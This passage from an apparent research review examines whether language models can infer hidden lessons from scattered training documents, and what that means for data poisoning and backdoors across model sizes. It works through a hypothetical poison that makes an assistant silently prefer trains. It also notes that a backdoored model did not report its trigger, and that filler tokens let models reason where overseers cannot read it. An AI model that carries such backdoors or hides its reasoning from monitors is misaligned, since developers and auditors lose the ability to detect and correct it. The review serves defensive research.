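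The argument is weaker for Mixture of Functions, where GPT-3.5 already fitted the data almost perfectly and GPT-4 had little room to improve. In Coins, it is not clear that GPT-4 inferred more. It was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating how biased a coin was, but it did better at telling biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-3.5 failed to do, and at questions such as how much to bet on heads. The researchers attribute part of this to GPT-4's better general reasoning. GPT-4's perfect record of 8 out of 8 is not evidence of a gain either, because if each GPT-4 model had the same chance of success as the GPT-3.5 models (22 in 24), all eight would succeed about half the time.

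The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in other ways, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers chose their settings in trials on GPT-3.5 alone, which may have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one. The comparison omits the Functions task, so there is no evidence on whether GPT-4 is better at combining two hidden functions, which was GPT-3.5's weakest point.

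The only comparison within one model family is in an appendix, where the researchers trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on Parity, using twelve times as many examples as for the GPT models. Both models beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at printing a variable's value, the most direct test of whether it had inferred the value, while the larger was better at using the value, for instance to work out which of two words a program would print. Results from one task at two model sizes are weak evidence, but they agree with the coin results and with the chatbot experiments, where small GPT-3 models could recall descriptions that they could not act on.

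Treutlein and colleagues asked for a careful study of scale within a single model family. None seems to exist yet, though one may have escaped notice. Evans includes four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning in his March 2026 reading list, but presents none as a comparison of model sizes.

### Training on the examples against reading them

Treutlein and colleagues also put the documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, using at most 200 at a time, chosen for their relevance to the question, and again allowing no chain of thought. On all five tasks, GPT-3.5's average performance across questions was worse this way than after fine-tuning. It beat its baselines on Functions and Mixture of Functions but essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity.

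The comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned models had trained on up to 32,000 relevant examples, but a shortage of examples probably does not explain the failure. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. An ideal observer could tell the two coin biases apart with 95% reliability from 200 flips, and could locate a city from far fewer distances. GPT-3.5 was given enough evidence but could not work through it in a single pass.

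A model that cannot infer a coin's bias from flips in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling flips from its training data when questioned. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the hidden value during fine-tuning.

Stronger models were also better at inferring hidden values from examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in preliminary trials, and GPT-4o did better on Locations, though still not as well as fine-tuning. These results suggest that a developer who checks for distributed poisons by showing a model batches of documents and asking what they imply could miss a latent that the same model would pick up by training on them. But the researchers did not test a model that was allowed to reason in writing, and such a model would probably do far better with distances and parities.

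### Does training only point to a concept the model already has?

When the paper appeared, some readers objected that "reasoning" was the wrong word for what the models had done. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, connected to everything it knew about Paris. At first, the name City 50337 faintly evokes many concepts. Each training step strengthens its link to whichever concepts make the distances easier to predict, and after thousands of steps the name strongly evokes Paris. Nothing else needs to change, because the model could already name Paris and describe its food. The same applies to an unfamiliar function such as *x* + 883. A model can discuss that function when it appears in the prompt, so the model must have some way to represent it.

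The researchers accepted that this could explain their results, but replied that the models learned to predict the examples much more reliably than they learned to describe the latent. If predicting the distances well simply meant evoking Paris, a model that predicted them well should also be able to say "Paris". One of the researchers then checked whether the fine-tuned models that were best at extending a function to numbers outside the training range were also the best at defining it, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. The case of *x* + 5 also fits the objection poorly, since GPT-3.5 presumably already had that concept and still failed to state it. The confusion of Ankara with Istanbul fits the objection better, because the model settled on the concept that was already easier to evoke.

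Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside a model to see what the training had changed. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that leave the original ones untouched. Suppose a layer of the model computes a long list of numbers *h* at some point in the text. The adapter changes it to

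*h* + *Δ*,

where *Δ* could in principle point in a different direction for every word. Wang and colleagues found that it almost always pointed along the same line, even when they gave the model an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. In effect, the adapter had learned a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers *v* that pushes the model towards one general idea.

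Wang and colleagues then trained *v* alone, without the adapters. This worked at least as well as the adapters on Locations, on Functions and on a task in which the model learned to consistently make either risky or safe choices. For the model trained on safe choices, the words that corresponded most closely to the adapter's vector included "cautious" and "lowering". They hypothesize, much as in the readers' objection, that the original model already represents the latent and that training steers it towards that representation.

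The words and word fragments closest to the learned vector for Tokyo had no apparent connection with the city. If training simply replaced the code name with the real one, the vector should resemble the difference between the model's internal states for the two names, but the resemblance was very slight. Training again from a different random start also gave a noticeably different vector. Evidently many different changes to a model can make it treat a code name as Tokyo.

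The results also depended on how much of the model Wang and colleagues trained. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, the model made the inference on Functions and had some success on Locations, but with adapters on every layer it almost completely failed on both. They think the single-layer version probably did better because it was less able to overfit, that is, to fit the training examples too closely to generalise from them.

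In another of their tasks, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind but could not report that it had a backdoor. That result would satisfy an attacker, and an auditor who relied on asking the model would have missed the backdoor.

In Locations, the steering vector acted only on the code name, which suggests that the model stores what it has inferred there. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a related method in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the embeddings of new tokens (the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them) on simple relations such as *a* < *b*, then test the model on tasks it has not seen. They find that performance varies with the task's complexity.

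Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a less flattering account in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, supported by experiments on five language models. They argue that models draw implications by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally linked, and that this mechanism produces both sound generalisation and hallucination. If they are right, a poisoner could teach a model a nonsensical association, but the model might also draw an unintended conclusion from the same fragments.

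### What each account predicts for larger models

If training only links the fragments to a concept the model already has, scale matters because larger models have more concepts. A larger model's concepts are presumably also more precise, so it might infer Ankara where GPT-3.5 inferred Istanbul. Once a model has the relevant concept, making it larger should help little. Even small models have the concept of preferring trains, so on this account there is no strong reason to expect the Tilda poison to work much better on a very large model. Scale would help more with latents that are strange or finely specified, such as a preference for trains only when the traveller is from the Larch office and rail costs more.

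Training may also sometimes build a rule the model did not have before. A larger model has more room for a complicated rule, but also more room to memorise the examples without finding any rule. The failure of the all-layer adapters hints at this danger, although that experiment varied the number of adjustable parameters while keeping the model the same size. If training does build new rules, larger models would not necessarily be easier to poison, and much would depend on whether the fragments were too numerous and varied for memorising to work well.

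Some readers of *Connecting the Dots* worried that a model could use one inferred rule to infer the next, and end up with patterns far removed from anything in its training data. GPT-3.5's 6-point margin on composition is little evidence of that. It remains an open question whether larger models could do it.

Finally, models of different sizes may infer a latent about equally well and differ mainly in what they can do with it. The coin results and the Llama comparison fit this account best. The Locations results fit it less well, because GPT-4 was much better at questions about the hidden cities, though it had also learned the distances better. If this account is right, size should have little effect on how well models state the latent, but their ability to act on it in new situations should improve along with general reasoning ability. Scale would then help the poisoner even if the inference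 itself did not improve, and a developer who tested only whether models could state the latent would underestimate the risk.

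## Combining two facts learned from separate documents

A model that trains on dozens of trip reports about Tilda has many chances to learn the same preference. The Larch office version of the poison gives the model only two documents, which it has to combine. When Balesni and colleagues tested this ability with invented facts, their models learned both facts but could not combine them without writing out their reasoning.

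### The invented couples

The researchers made up 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city, as with Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 chains, the training data contained the two single facts and also the combined question, answered both directly and step by step. These examples gave the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the models trained only on the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the combined question for the test. They wrote each question in 30 ways, producing 68,580 question-answer pairs.

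The researchers fine-tuned four models on this data: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four then answered the single questions almost perfectly, though they could have memorised the wording because the test reused questions from training. They also did well on the new combined questions when they reasoned step by step, so they had learned the facts in a usable form. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to chance, which is close to zero with so many cities to choose from.

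A model might fail to name the right city and still find it slightly more likely than the others. The researchers looked for this in the loss, which for a single answer is

−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If Llama had made even a faint connection between Russ and Showing, its loss on the correct answers would have been lower than its loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. For both Llama and Qwen, the two were nearly identical throughout training. The researchers could not run this check on the OpenAI models.

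The practice examples made the test easier than a poisoning attack would be. When the researchers trained Llama on the single facts alone, it recalled them just as well but was much worse at combining them, even when it wrote out its reasoning. A poisoner's documents would not include such practice, although a model that its developer has trained to reason at length may not need it.

### Two repairs that failed

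A network's layers process text in a fixed order. To answer in a single pass, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the birthplace is stored too early, the model has already passed that layer when it retrieves the spouse's name. Balesni and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole problem, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in a workable order and accuracy would be around 50% instead of zero.

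Researchers tried to force Llama to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the early layers on facts about spouses, then only the middle layers on facts about birthplaces, and finally the whole network on the combined questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Their other repair rewarded Llama for working out the bridge entity internally. They trained it to minimise

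*L* = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + *c* · *L*<sub>aux</sub>,

where *L*<sub>LM</sub> is the usual error in predicting text and *c* sets the weight of the added term. *L*<sub>aux</sub> is large when the model's internal state, at the point where the question describes the spouse, does not match the spouse's name. Llama learned to produce the right names for the couples it had practised on, but this did not carry over to the others, and its accuracy on the test did not improve. The added term encouraged only the first step. Nothing in it pushed the model to use the name to look up a city.

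### Facts that share a document

Llama did better in several easier versions of the test. All the results in this table are for answers without written reasoning.

| Where Llama 3 8B met the two facts | Accuracy on the combined question |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| The same, with facts about 3 other couples in between | Lower, but above chance |
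| The same, with facts about 10 other couples in between | Chance, though the loss was still better than random |
| Both invented, in the prompt, among facts about 10 other couples | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% |

The researchers always put the spouse before the birthplace in the shared documents, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They suggest the improvement occurs because a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" in one document can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. Adding details about the couple's heights and climbing trips made little difference. Adding facts about other couples lowered accuracy more. Above-chance accuracy with three other couples doesn't prove reasoning, because a model that remembered only which four cities shared a document with Russ would guess the right one a quarter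 of the time.

A poisoner who put both facts in one document would lose much of the concealment. A page with both facts, that Tilda follows the Larch office's rules and that those rules require trains, makes the lesson almost explicit. An attacker could separate the two sentences with pages of other material, but Llama's results suggest that the effect weakens as more unrelated facts come between them. The attacker doesn't fully control whether the facts appear together, though. If a travel blogger reads both documents and mentions the two facts in one post, the inference becomes easier for the model.

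The prompt can also supply one of the facts. If an operator tells the model in its instructions that it follows the Larch office's rules, the model only has to recall what those rules require, which all four models could do.

### Links to what the model already knows

The last row of the table comes from 17 small training sets, each with about 20 facts that connect fictional people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned about Scala, so the researchers could ask who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). They used 63 types of question. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of about 64%. It scored 20%, nearly a third of that. Scores varied widely with the kind of entity.

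This result surprised Balesni and colleagues. The model used a fact from fine-tuning in silent inference, which suggests that such facts are not always stored in a form that prevents this. The researchers had trained for more rounds than in the main experiment and without paraphrases, but preliminary trials indicated that these differences did not explain the gap. The food questions in the Locations task had a similar form, because GPT-3.5 had to link a new code name to what it already knew about a city's country.

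An attacker could plant only one of the two facts and rely on the model already knowing the other. Suppose some documents mention that Tilda's makers modelled its travel habits on Greta Thunberg's. The documents don't mention trains, but the model already knows that Thunberg avoids flying. The attacker has less to write, and there is no second set of planted documents to find. But a human reader probably also knows that Thunberg avoids flying, and could draw the conclusion from a single document. The inferences that are easiest for a model are therefore often the easiest for an inspector too, unless they depend on knowledge that the model has and most people lack.

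In this experiment the invented fact always came first in the chain, so the 20% figure does not cover the reverse order. A poisoner might want that order, planting a new rule when the model already knows whose rules an established assistant follows.

### Real facts and shortcuts

When both facts are real, a correct answer is harder to interpret. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. The model could answer correctly without using the year, by naming the country that appears most often alongside Johansson.

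Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions about real people, companies and places, such as who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians. They counted a question only if the model knew both single facts and could not answer it with part of the question missing. The models did much better with written reasoning, and without it many scored zero on most types of question. The gap may be narrowing as models grow. The researchers do not treat this as proof that larger models are better at combining facts, because a model may have read the combined answer during pretraining. A larger model has probably memorised more such answers, so its score could rise even if it were no better at combining facts.

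Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. They later built a test that leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year, so no single number describes how well a model combines facts. A poison that depended on a date would probably have been far less reliable on those models than one that depended on a country.

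### Newer models and the effect of scale

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found much higher scores on newer models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), he asks questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The links are arbitrary enough that few models will have been trained on text that states the answer, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Most of his bridge entities are numbers, so they resemble the years in the earlier test more than the countries.

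GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt got the Opus and Gemini figures by using what he calls filler tokens. He added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more text to process but no new information. Without the filler, Opus 4 scored 17% on two-hop questions and Gemini scored 46%. A model can apparently use irrelevant text to do some reasoning that an overseer would not see by reading that text.

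The Gemini result needs some caution because the model's reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model and marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score.

These scores show that newer models can be much better at silent composition, but they are weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of these models, which also differ in their data and training. Progress was also uneven, as Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

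Greenblatt also compared adding two facts with using one result to look up another. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. It was right only 7.3% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Recalling two facts at once is evidently much easier for these models than using one result to look up the next.

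One reader asked when combining facts from separate documents would matter, since a model will usually have seen the relevant facts together somewhere. Greenblatt agreed that the information a misaligned model needs would usually be more closely associated than the facts in his questions. A distributed poison may be an exception, because the attacker can invent facts that don't appear together anywhere else.

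*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of size under more controlled conditions, using models of up to 8 billion parameters pretrained on as many as a trillion tokens. The prompt contains all the facts needed: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that requires the model to follow one of these links. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, the standard design for language models, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text. Other prompt wordings and answer formats gave similar results.

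However, size cannot be the only factor. Llama 3 8B is no larger than those transformers, yet it beat chance when its prompt contained facts about 11 couples. Meta trained it on far more text and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. This form of the task is now easy for frontier models. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the facts it needed and repeated the problem several times, it followed chains of two and three links without error.

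These results do not settle how models handle invented facts in separate documents, the case closest to the Larch office poison. In that case, GPT-4o did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four scores at chance cannot show a trend, and Balesni and colleagues say the effect of scale remains unclear. Greenblatt tested only facts the models already knew, and he notes that models seem to handle invented facts differently. His results give reason to doubt that the failure is permanent, but they do not show that a newer model would pass the test GPT-4o failed.

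### When the model can write out its reasoning

All four models could combine the invented facts when they reasoned in writing, as many deployed systems do. GPT-4o was worse at this than GPT-4o mini, possibly because of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so even here the stronger model was not easier to teach. Still, an assistant that reasons before it acts could probably complete the Larch office chain if it looked for it.

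The model might not retrieve the two facts without a cue. The test questions name both links, since they ask for the *birth city* of Russ's *spouse*, but a customer who wants to get to Vienna doesn't mention the Larch office. The model would have to identify whose travel rules apply to Tilda without being asked, then recall what those rules require. It is more likely to do so if its instructions mention company policy. Success on questions that spell out the chain therefore overstates how often a poisoned model would follow it unprompted.

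An overseer who reads the model's reasoning may see nothing suspicious. "Tilda follows the Larch office's rules, so I should book the train" looks like an assistant doing its job. The overseer would have to check where the rule came from to discover that it was planted. Reasoning that ended in a secret loyalty would be easier to spot, because the conclusion would be alarming.

Balesni and colleagues began by asking whether oversight could rely on models' written reasoning. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the step, any complicated plan would have to appear in that reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. Llama's 20% score with one familiar fact is evidence against relying on this, and the later results for Gemini 3 Pro are stronger evidence. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly, by having AI agents attempt realistic tasks while another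 model reads their reasoning. To cover distributed poisons, testers would first have to plant the separate facts in training, then check whether the agent ever acts on their combination without writing down the link.

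## Whether size or exposure repairs failed composition

GPT-4o learned the facts about the invented couples but could not combine them without writing out its reasoning. It may have been too small, in which case a larger successor should succeed. Or it may have failed because those facts appeared only separately in its training data, in which case a larger model trained on the same documents would fail too. Outsiders cannot settle this with a commercial model because they don't know everything it was trained on. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on facts they made up.

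### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer, place of work, one friend and one enemy. They split the people into an exposed half and an unexposed half, and kept friendships and enmities within each half. They trained every model on five versions of each person's biography. Only people in the exposed half also appeared in training text that combined two facts, such as the birth city of someone's friend.

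To test the effect of size, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. They pretrained the models on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions, including combined questions about exposed people. For unexposed people, models of all three sizes recalled 93% to 94% of the single facts but answered 1% of the combined questions correctly. Too little training is unlikely to explain this gap, since pretraining repeated the biographies several hundred times.

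The result covers only a sixfold range of model sizes, and every score is at the floor. Only exact answers counted, so a larger model that ranked the right city second would have scored no better than a smaller one that ranked it hundredth. Measuring the probability of the right answer, as Balesni and colleagues did with Llama, would have shown whether the larger models were getting closer.

Karmim and colleagues then added combined facts about exposed people to the pretraining text, in nine different mixes, and reported results for models of about 124 million parameters. Some added sentences left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named her ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). Sentences that named the friend, used alone, left accuracy on exposed people at 2%, probably because the model could predict "Ashford" from "Delia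 Crane" and ignore Marcus. Sentences that left her out raised accuracy to 54%, and the best mix, which used both kinds in ordinary English and in a database notation, reached 76%. With every mix, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for unexposed people and for questions with three links, even when those questions were about exposed people.

The 76% is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but a sentence like the one about Marcus's friend already states the answer, so the model may have remembered it. One of the paper's tables gives some support to this. On questions where the model got both single facts right, the best mix scored 60%, which is lower than its overall score. A model that was chaining the facts should do better on those questions. The comparison is rough because the paper's accuracy tables don't quite agree with one another.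 The researchers also suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people instead of a reusable skill.

If so, this kind of exposure doesn't help someone who wants to hide a lesson. The sentence that taught the model about Marcus's friend corresponds to a document saying that the office Tilda answers to requires trains, which nearly reveals the lesson.

### Why the second fact is the obstacle

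Exposure can also mean, more weakly, that the model has used a fact in some combination, though not the one the test asks about. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that this weaker exposure also matters, but mostly for the second fact in the chain. They trained a model on questions that combine facts, but kept certain facts out of the second position. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, although it could use them first. The more often a fact had come second in training, the sooner the model could answer new questions that used it there.

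Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain how this happens in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities, and on 273,600 combined questions built from 95% of those facts. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts. In the earlier example, a combined question would be "Russ, spouse, birthplace", and the model would have to supply the city. The model processes such a question as follows.

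1. The lower layers look up Russ's spouse. By about the fifth layer, the model's internal state at the word "spouse" stands for Hay.
2. The upper layers carry that state over to the word "birthplace" and look up where Hay was born.
3. Training on the single fact "Hay, birthplace, Showing" doesn't teach the upper layers to do this. Hay's name is there in the text, so the lower layers do the whole lookup, and by the fifth layer the state already stands for Showing. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output word.
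4. The upper layers therefore learn Hay's birthplace only if some combined question in training used that fact as its second step. Otherwise the fact stays in the lower layers, which have finished their work by the time the model has identified Hay.

The researchers tested this by blocking the upper layers from reading earlier words. Blocking access to the entity's name made little difference on single facts, but blocking access to the word that carried the bridge entity cut accuracy on combined questions to nearly zero. In another test, they trained the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This substantially improved the model's answers to combined questions, even though the extra training included no such questions.

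The first fact is less of a problem, because after long training the model represents Hay in much the same way whichever fact led to her. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state for an entity with its state for the same entity from a different fact, the trained model usually still answered correctly.

This may also explain why the models of Balesni and colleagues scored zero rather than the roughly 50% expected if facts were spread evenly across the layers. On this account, models store single facts where their lower layers can use them.

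The Larch office poison is limited by its second fact, that the office's rules require trains. If the attacker invented the office, the model has probably never used that fact as the second step of an inference. A planted first fact that leads to a familiar second one should work better, as it did when Llama 3 8B had to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language. The same account predicts failure when an attacker instead plants a new rule and relies on the model having already learned whom it applies to. It also explains why writing out the reasoning helps, since the lower layers can then do both lookups.

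### Reusing the layers

If composition fails because the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to run the lower layers twice. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model passes the text through a block of layers, then feeds the result back through the same block. A fact found on the first pass is then available on the second. Zhang and colleagues built such a model by making the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four. The table shows accuracy on new combined questions, grouped by whether training had used each fact in other combinations.

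| First fact used in other combinations? | Second fact used in other combinations? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | Almost 0% | 97% |
| No | No | Almost 0% | 84% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report lower figures for the looped model, 80% for the second row and 60% for the last. With either set of figures, the looped model does far better than the ordinary model in the last two rows. On real facts from Wikidata, written as ordinary sentences, looped models scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact had not been combined with others in training, and 62% to 66% when neither fact had.

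Extra layers helped once the design let the model reuse what it had learned. Looped models with more layers, up to 24, generalised better and faster, while one with four layers scored about 10% on the hardest questions.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) make the comparison most relevant to size. They trained a four-layer model that runs its layers twice and an ordinary eight-layer model. Both do the same amount of computation, but the looped model has half as many layers of parameters. The looped model learned to combine facts that had never appeared in any combination, but the ordinary model never did, however long they trained it.

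The looped model's result conflicts with the claim that exposure is strictly necessary. Karmim and colleagues write that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal", but they tested only ordinary designs. The looped model had also seen no combination involving the test facts, yet it learned to combine other facts and applied the skill to these. Kohli and colleagues compare their test to obscure knowledge that appears in pretraining only as plain text and never as part of an answer to a reasoning question. Fragments planted by an attacker also fit that description.

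The looped model memorised its training data after roughly 100 passes but combined the unfamiliar facts only after about 10,000, and few web documents are repeated nearly that often. Looping more times sped up learning, but too many loops at test time made answers worse, which the researchers call overthinking. If developers adopt looped designs for large models, poisons that chain two facts could become more feasible without any increase in size, which is a reason to watch architecture as well as parameter counts.

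### Longer chains need more practice

An attacker might split a lesson into three or four pieces to make each one look more innocent. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training a model needs to follow chains of facts of different lengths. They trained GPT-2 models on all the individual facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor", and on a sample of the questions that combine those facts, then tested them on the remaining questions.

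The model reached almost perfect accuracy on two-link questions after 20,000 practice questions. It needed 200,000 to pass 80% with three links and 2 million with four. On a smaller set of people and relations, the figures for two, three and four links were 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000. The researchers call this growth exponential, which fits the numbers, although three chain lengths are few data points for fitting a curve.

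The number of possible questions grows even faster. With 20 relations and 100 starting people, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 questions with two links and 100 × 20⁴ = 16 million with four. The 2 million practice questions were therefore an eighth of the possible four-link questions. The variety of combinations seems to be the main reason the model needed so many examples. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-link questions from 20,000 examples.

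Model size made almost no difference to the training budget needed. On the smaller set, GPT-2 medium and large needed the same budgets as GPT-2 small, though the researchers ran each model only once and tried only a few budgets, so they could have missed a modest reduction. The order of training mattered far more. When the model learned two-link questions first, then three-link and finally four-link ones, the budget for four-link questions on the larger set fell from 2 million to 100,000.

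The model also needs enough layers, because it looks up the links one after another. In trials on the smaller set, three layers were enough to score 96% on two-link questions but only 55% with three links and 38% with four. With five layers, the four-link score reached 95%. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of layers *L* for a chain of *k* links:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*),

where *p* is the number of bits in each stored number, *d* is the width of the model and *H* is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The bound holds for the hardest sets of relations, and it assumes that where the model looks in the text does not depend on the person asked about. It shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the chain, but it has no practical force. At GPT-2's width of 768, with 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer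 only for chains of more than about a million links. The trials are better evidence, and by their standard even the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, has ample depth for a poison that chains two facts.

A poisoner would not normally supply the practice questions, so they would have to come from the rest of the training data. Ordinary text probably contains far fewer four-link questions than two-link ones. Splitting a lesson into more pieces would make it harder to spot but also much less likely to work silently.

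### Can a model be too large?

Karmim and colleagues also say that scaling can worsen composition by encouraging models to memorise. They cite an earlier version of Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, but the current version supports only a weaker claim.

Wang and colleagues trained models of many sizes on single facts from knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by named relations. They tested whether the models could fill in missing facts that followed from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. No training text stated such rules, so the model had to infer them from repeated patterns and then apply them. The task therefore combines inductive inference and composition. Each question offered ten possible answers.

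After long training, error on the test questions first fell with model size and then rose, while error on the training data kept falling. The largest models were overfitting. But when the researchers took each model at its best point in training, the larger ones could match the best result, though smaller ones reached it too. So a larger model does worse only if its developer trains it too long on the same limited data, which the developer can avoid by watching test performance. These results don't suggest that scale will protect a model from poisons by making it reason badly.

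The study also offers evidence in favour of size. Wang and colleagues define the optimal size as the smallest at which a model can reach the best result, and they find that it depends on how complicated the facts are. They measure this by imagining a random walk through the network and asking how unpredictable it is:

*H*(*G*) = *N*<sub>e</sub> × (log *λ* + *H*<sup>r</sup>),

where *N*<sub>e</sub> is the number of entities. The term log *λ* measures uncertainty about which entity comes next, and *H*<sup>r</sup> measures uncertainty about which relation leads there. Each extra bit of *H* called for about 124 more parameters. That works out at 0.008 bits per parameter, compared with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for plain memorisation. The two measures of information differ, but the gap suggests that drawing conclusions from facts takes far more capacity than storing them.

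Below the optimal size, larger models reason better. Web text contains far more entities and relations than these graphs, so its optimal size could be very large. The formula predicted the right size for one real knowledge graph with about 14,500 entities, but this doesn't show that it would work for a pretraining corpus.

### From 774 million parameters to frontier models

Karmim and colleagues expect their result to hold for much larger models. They cite earlier work that found a gap between recalling facts and combining them in models of up to 175 billion parameters. Scores in their own experiments also did not improve with model size. They mainly argue that the failure comes from missing exposure, and that extra parameters cannot replace it.

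The earlier work is weaker support than it sounds. A model with such a gap may still answer many combined questions correctly, because the gap only requires that it miss some for which it knows both facts. Accuracy for the unexposed people was at the floor, which is a different kind of failure. Frontier models have also improved a great deal on two-hop questions about known facts.

The small models were also pretrained on very little text, about 60 million distinct tokens of biography repeated many times, and had no other source from which to learn how facts combine. A frontier model is trained on obituaries, histories and company reports that often mention where someone's wife was born or who owns someone's employer. Karmim and colleagues accept that related facts appearing together in long documents might have the same effect as the sentences they added, but say they cannot determine this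 from their experiment.

This reply works well for familiar facts. Scale includes training data, so a larger model has usually been trained on more text that combines such facts. Exposure therefore comes partly from scale, and a poison that leads from a planted fact to a familiar one should become more feasible as models grow.

The reply is much less convincing for facts the attacker invents. More web text gives a model no practice with the Larch office's rules if nobody writes about them. GPT-4o was pretrained on a real corpus and still scored at chance on the invented couples. However, it learned those facts in fine-tuning, and pretraining may store facts in a more usable way. For ordinary, unlooped models that answer without written reasoning, greater size alone will probably do little for a poison whose second fact appears nowhere else.

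A better test would mix invented biographies into the ordinary pretraining text of models from one family, ranging from about a billion parameters to at least a hundred billion. Some of the people would never appear in combined statements, and the researchers would track the probability of the right answer as well as exact matches. If that probability rose with model size for these people, it would be strong evidence against exposure being a fixed limit.

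## Poisons that state their lesson outright, at several model sizes

Researchers have already run something like that pretraining test with direct poisons, training models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch. These experiments bear on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a larger model learns more from the same poison. The second is that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same as models and their training data grow together.

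### Early results that pointed both ways

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions, and planted examples containing the phrase "James Bond" in the training data. In their main experiment, the poison taught the models to label any text with that phrase as positive. The training data came from ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. They tested the models on thirteen other tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is a threat, using only hostile texts that mentioned James Bond.

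With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled hostile texts positive more than twice as often as the 770-million one. The 11-billion-parameter model was wrong no more often than the 3-billion one, which was already wrong nearly every time. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

Those poisoned examples had false labels, such as a hostile sentence marked as positive, but a variant used only true labels. For example, a review saying that James Bond rescued a dull film is correctly marked as positive, so someone checking that example alone would find nothing wrong. The lesson lies in how consistently the phrase and the label appear together, so this variant is the closest of these direct poisons to a distributed one. A hundred such examples produced an error rate of 24.8% in the smallest model and 55.6% in what appears to be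 the 3-billion-parameter one. However, each example still contained both the phrase and the label, so a model could learn the link by repetition.

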